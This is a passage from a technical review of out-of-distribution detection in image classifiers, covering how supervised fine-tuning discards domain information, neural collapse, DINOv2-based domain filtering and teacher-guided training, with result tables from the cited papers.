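None of these studies tested DINOv2 or DINOv3 on facial expressions, so that test would be particularly informative. If the distance scores improved with model size, weak features would explain most of the earlier failure. If they did not, the probes would help show whether even very large models discard information about expression.

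## What supervised training discards, and detectors that combine both kinds of features

Frozen self-supervised features separate one domain from another almost perfectly but often miss an unknown class within a domain. Training on labels improves the second ability at the expense of the first. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues applied the same nearest-neighbour distance to the smallest DINOv2 model before and after fine-tuning it on the labels of the known classes. These are averages over single-domain datasets, with FPR95 again the share of known images wrongly flagged:

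| | Frozen | Fine-tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, held-out classes | 65.1% | 75.8% |
| AUROC, other domains | 99.6% | 91.0% |
| FPR95, held-out classes | 79.7% | 61.9% |
| FPR95, other domains | 0.9% | 25.4% |

Labels raised AUROC for held-out classes from 73.4% to 92.6% on satellite images, but only from 67.5% to 69.4% on food images.

### Why a classifier may ignore the domain

If every training image is a tissue slide, recognising a tissue slide does not help a classifier tell one tissue from another. The classifier therefore has no reason to encode this information. Yang and colleagues turn the idea into a theorem that mirrors their label blindness theorem. It assumes the following:

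- The input consists of two independent parts, the domain features x_d and the class features x_y.
- Every training image comes from the same domain, and within that domain the label y depends only on x_y.
- Training reaches a minimal sufficient representation z for y.

The conclusion is that the representation z contains no information about the domain features x_d, so I(x_d; z) = 0. The paper calls this domain feature collapse. The short proof of the label blindness theorem also works here if the class label replaces the pretext target and the domain features replace expression. The paper's example is a model that might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores the colour.

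The inference from training images to new domains has the same gap as before, because the training loss doesn't depend on the encoder's output for images from other domains. An encoder that identifies the tissue on every slide would have the same training loss if it also gave a distinct output for those images.

If the domain features are constant across the training set, I(x_d; z) is zero for every representation, even a complete copy of the image. We therefore cannot use the theorem to predict how a tissue classifier will respond to an X-ray. That depends on how the network generalises, which we can only learn from experiments.

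### How labelled classifiers respond to other domains

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using two thirds of the classes in each dataset. They tested it on eight collections from other domains, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays.

For the colon-tissue classifier, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average FPR95 of 53.0%. It ranged from 3.3% on chest X-rays to 96.1% on textures, which is no better than guessing. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for handwritten digits, but its detailed results show 38.2%.) On satellite images, MSP had an FPR95 of 49.8% for other domains and 41.3% for held-out kinds of land use, even though the held-out kinds should be harder to detect.

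MSP uses only the classifier's outputs, however. With six known classes, the network computes six outputs from 2,048 features. If the features change at right angles to all six sets of weights, the outputs stay the same, however large the change. Distance scores use the features themselves and did much better on the same networks:

| Score | Colon tissue, FPR95 | Kidney tissue, FPR95 | Average, FPR95 |
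|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.0% | 76.6% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 13.2% | 31.6% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 12.5% | 3.8% | 16.2% |

The Mahalanobis score averaged an AUROC of 94.4% on other domains with the ResNet-50 and 93.4% with the fine-tuned DINOv2. These results rule out I(x_d; z) = 0. On kidney tissue, the Mahalanobis threshold misses 5% of images from other domains and wrongly flags 3.8% of known ones. If the two groups are equally common, the error rate is 4.4%, and Fano's inequality implies that the features carry at least 0.74 of the 1 bit needed to tell the groups apart.

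Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure I(x_d; z) directly and that a detector can do poorly even when the features contain plenty of domain information.

Some of the surviving information may come from pretraining on ImageNet, but pretraining is unlikely to be the only source. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with a contrastive loss that uses labels, the Mahalanobis score still had an average AUROC of 87.6%.

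### Neural collapse and effective rank

In March 2026, the same research group offered a geometric explanation in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. Yang and colleagues argue that supervised training concentrates the features' variation in the few directions that separate the classes, so the features vary little in the directions that would reveal a new domain. They call this domain-sensitivity collapse.

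Its extreme form is neural collapse, which appears late in the training of many classifiers. *MahaVar* (2026) describes the features of each class shrinking towards their average, and the class averages spreading out as evenly as possible. Six averages span at most five dimensions, so a fully collapsed network with six classes uses only five of its 2,048 feature dimensions.

To measure this concentration, Yang and colleagues use the effective rank:

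r = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of the features' total variance in direction j. If five directions have equal variance, r is 5. If one of them has 90% of the variance and the other four split the rest equally, r is about 1.6.

The table gives the effective rank of each ResNet-50 after training with labels. The FPR95 figures are for the Mahalanobis score on other domains, from similar networks in *Domain Feature Collapse*:

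| Dataset | Known classes | Effective rank | FPR95, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 36.9% |
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 12.5% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 3.8% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 6.3% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 13.7% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 52.1% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 13.9% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 44.2% |

In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, as the geometric account predicts. But the account also implies that networks with a low rank for their number of classes should be worse at detecting inputs from other domains, and the table doesn't show this. The kidney tissue dataset has a low rank and the best detection, while the rock dataset has by far the highest rank and nearly the worst detection. The rank correlation between effective rank per class and FPR95 is about +0.4, but the account predicts a negative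 correlation. Eight datasets are too few for a firm conclusion. The rock dataset also has only 1,245 training images, too few to reliably estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on nearest-neighbour scores. Under this bound, known and unknown inputs must have similar scores if they look alike in the main class directions and the rest of each feature vector is short.

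AUROC, however, depends on the order of the scores, not the size of the gap. If neural collapse is complete, every known image sits exactly at its class average. If every unknown image is then 0.1 from the nearest class average, the nearest-neighbour distance is 0 for known images and 0.1 for unknown ones, so AUROC is 100%. (The gap of 0.1 also exceeds the published limit, which is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 in this case, because the proof bounds squared distances but applies the result to ordinary ones.) Collapse ruins detection only if the network maps unknown images onto the class averages, or so close to them that ordinary variation hides the difference.

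Real networks do not seem to discard domain information completely. Yang and colleagues split each dataset into known and held-out classes in five ways. In 38 of the 40 resulting tests, inputs from the held-out classes had more energy outside the main directions, on average, than inputs from the known classes. This suggests that domain information is faint rather than erased, though a difference in averages doesn't show how well a detector could separate the two groups.

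*CORE* (2026) found a similar signal in other networks trained with labels. It compares the direction of each feature vector's orthogonal residual, the part left over after projection, with the average residual for the predicted class. Known inputs matched this average better than unknown ones in all five settings. The difference in cosine similarity was 0.267 and 0.325 for two transformers, but only 0.048 to 0.086 for convolutional networks.

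Class information can also survive in the small variation that remains after features appear to collapse. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. After the features had collapsed into five groups, the researchers split each group in two by clustering, without using labels. A linear classifier trained on the resulting ten clusters identified the original classes with more than 93% accuracy, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels.

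Studies disagree about whether neural collapse helps or harms detection. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that it makes networks insensitive to simple geometric structures. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found that stronger collapse improved detection but made the features generalise worse.

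Some detectors use this pattern. NeCo, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe, measures the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the main directions of the known data and flags inputs for which that share is small. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* combines a feature vector's length with its closeness to the classifier's weights. On the single-domain ResNet-50s, that detector averaged an FPR95 of 36.1% for other domains, much worse than the Mahalanobis score's 16.2%.

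The example with distances of 0 and 0.1 suggests how both views could be right. Tight clusters of known images make it easy to spot an image that falls outside them, but they don't help if the network places unknown images inside them.

### Domain filtering

*Domain Feature Collapse* proposes using the frozen features to recognise the domain and the labelled features to recognise the class. The method, domain filtering, has four steps:

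1. Run the known training images through a frozen DINOv2 model and measure each one's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour.
2. Take the 99th percentile of these distances as the threshold.
3. Flag any new image whose distance exceeds the threshold.
4. Pass the remaining images to an ordinary detector that uses the features of a network trained with labels.

Averaging the two detectors' scores instead would let each detector add errors to the combined score on inputs it handles poorly. The filter avoids most of these errors because it leaves images from the known domain to the labelled detector.

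The table shows the average FPR95 with and without the filter, excluding rocks. ReAct is a score that caps unusually large feature values before computing the classifier's outputs:

| Labelled network and score | Other domains, without filter | Other domains, with filter | Held-out classes, without filter | Held-out classes, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 25.8% | 2.5% | 64.4% | 64.3% |
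| ResNet-50, ReAct | 47.7% | 4.1% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 16.2% | 11.8% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 25.4% | 3.2% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 18.5% | 2.9% | 62.5% | 62.1% |

The filter improved the nearest-neighbour score's detection of images from other domains on every dataset and in all five random splits. It hardly changed the results on held-out classes, because those images belong to the known domain and most of them pass through the filter.

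DINOv2 might have seen images like the out-of-distribution ones during pretraining, so Yang and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, a domain they considered new to it. With colon tissue as the known data, the filter reduced ReAct's FPR95 on X-rays from 41.0% to 0.4%. However, this pair was not hard for every detector, since MSP alone already reached 3.3%.

With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the filter should wrongly flag about 1% of new images from the known classes. Raising the threshold to the 99.9th percentile reduces these false flags but lets more outside images through. With the ResNet-50 and nearest-neighbour score, the higher threshold raises average FPR95 on other domains from 2.5% to 7.7%.

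The filter's threshold is far too high for the Rocks dataset because some images look very different from the rest, including a marble countertop labelled as marble. The threshold is about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. At that threshold, the filter reduced FPR95 on other domains only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Moving the threshold to the 98th percentile reduced FPR95 to 27.9%.

The fixed cut-off was probably the problem, because the frozen features' nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 6.6% on rocks when used directly as a score. Only about 12 of the 1,245 training images lie above the 99th percentile, so a few odd photographs can determine where the cut-off falls.

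The filter's success shows that frozen features make domain differences easy to detect. Yang and colleagues also treat it as strong evidence for their theorem, but adding a good domain detector would reduce errors whether the labelled features lacked domain information or contained it but the original score didn't use it.

### Teacher-guided training

Domain filtering needs two networks whenever the system checks an image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* instead transfers some of DINOv2's domain information into the labelled network during training. Yang and colleagues call this teacher-guided training, with the frozen DINOv2 as the teacher and the labelled network as the student:

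1. Compute the teacher's features for the training images and average them by class.
2. Remove the directions in which the class averages differ. The remainder, or residual u, mostly reflects variation within classes, such as style and image source.
3. Train the student to name the class and also to predict the residual through a small extra network h.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra network after training.

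The loss in step 3 is:

L = L_class + λ(1 − cos(h(z), u)), averaged over the training images

L_class is the usual classification loss, and λ sets the weight of the second task. The cosine is 1 when the predicted residual points in the right direction.

The table shows average FPR95 over eight datasets, this time including rocks. ViM is a score that combines the classifier's outputs with the length of the feature vector outside the main directions:

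| Student and score | Other domains, before | Other domains, after | Held-out classes, before | Held-out classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| ResNet-50, ViM | 26.4% | 15.7% | 70.1% | 60.7% |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 22.3% | 21.5% | 68.3% | 64.2% |
| DINOv2, ViM | 22.6% | 22.2% | 64.1% | 59.1% |

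For the ResNet-50, FPR95 on other domains fell by about 11 to 12 points. (For the nearest-neighbour score, the paper reports 12.87 points in its text but 12.27 in its table.) The gains were much smaller when the student was also a DINOv2 model. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a student already resembles its teacher and so has less to learn.

The teacher's Mahalanobis score reached 1.1% on other domains, so the student learned only part of the teacher's ability. Domain filtering came closer to that figure in several combinations, although its averages exclude rocks and cover different datasets.

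The improvement on held-out classes is more surprising, because step 2 removes the differences between known classes. But the residual can still contain features that vary within those classes, and such features may help to distinguish an unknown class.

The training may also improve the network more generally, so the detection gains do not prove the geometric explanation. Classification accuracy rose by 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 on food, though it fell by 4.1 on yoga poses. Effective rank usually rose, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue, but the average for waste fell from 79.0 to 64.9.

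The best value of λ also depends on the score. On satellite images, increasing λ from 1 to 2 lowered FPR95 on other domains from 28.7% to 14.6% with the ReAct score but raised it from 10.2% to 24.5% with the SCALE score. An engineer without examples of unknown inputs would have no direct way to find the best λ.

### Evidence from graph learning

*Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning* (October 2026) gives separate evidence that supervised and self-supervised features complement each other. Hao, Chen and colleagues trained networks on graphs, where each item is a node with links to others. Their Co-Train method uses one network trained with labels and another trained with a self-supervised loss. It multiplies each self-supervised feature by a learned weight between 0 and 1, then adds it to the corresponding supervised feature.

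One test used a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers in 40 subject areas. The researchers trained on papers published up to 2011 and classified papers from three periods between 2014 and 2020. Co-Train beat the better of its two separate networks by 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the period and the self-supervised loss. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from the self-supervised features and how much from having a second network.

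How the features were combined also mattered. Another of their methods classifies a node separately in each set of features, by its similarity to labelled nodes, and then combines the two predictions. On the citation network, the two sets of features disagreed so often that the method gave the self-supervised prediction a weight of only 0.01.

All these tests measure generalisation, meaning how well a network assigns known labels after the data have changed. None includes an unknown class for a detector to flag. A feature can help classify a newer paper without helping to recognise a new subject area.

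### Held-out classes and the value of a few labels

Neither domain filtering nor teacher-guided training reliably detects held-out classes. Their best average FPR95 is about 59% to 60%, so a detector that catches 95% of unknown images would also wrongly flag about six in ten known ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang et al.) calls this problem "largely unsolved".

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, using labels for all the training images of known classes lowered average FPR95 on held-out classes from 79.7% to about 60% at best. Labeling only a small fraction of those images is unlikely to do better with the same methods. It might bring much of the same benefit on datasets where labels helped a lot, such as satellite images, but the study did not vary the number of labels.

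A few labelled examples of unknown classes help with a different problem, that of identifying which features matter, as in the earlier example with 512 features. But examples of one unknown class may not help with the next. Photographs of disgusted faces can lead a detector to focus on the nose, while another unknown expression might differ from the known ones only around the eyes.

Labelled unknown images could also help an engineer choose between detectors, but this takes more than a handful. Suppose one detector catches 60% of unknown images and another catches 70%. If the engineer tests each on a separate set of 50, the standard error of the difference is:

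√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 9.5 percentage points

That is almost as large as the difference itself. With 500 images for each detector, the standard error falls to 3 points.

No published study appears to have measured how many labels it takes to detect held-out classes within a single domain. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains detectors on a few labelled images, but it tests them on ImageNet and similar datasets, whose classes cover many kinds of object. *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready* (2026) has a design that would suit such a study. It trains classifiers on frozen DINOv2 features of space-telescope images with 1%, 5%, 10% and 100% of the available labels, and it counts the labels used to choose each classifier's final version as part of the label budget. But it measures only how well the classifiers recognise known classes.
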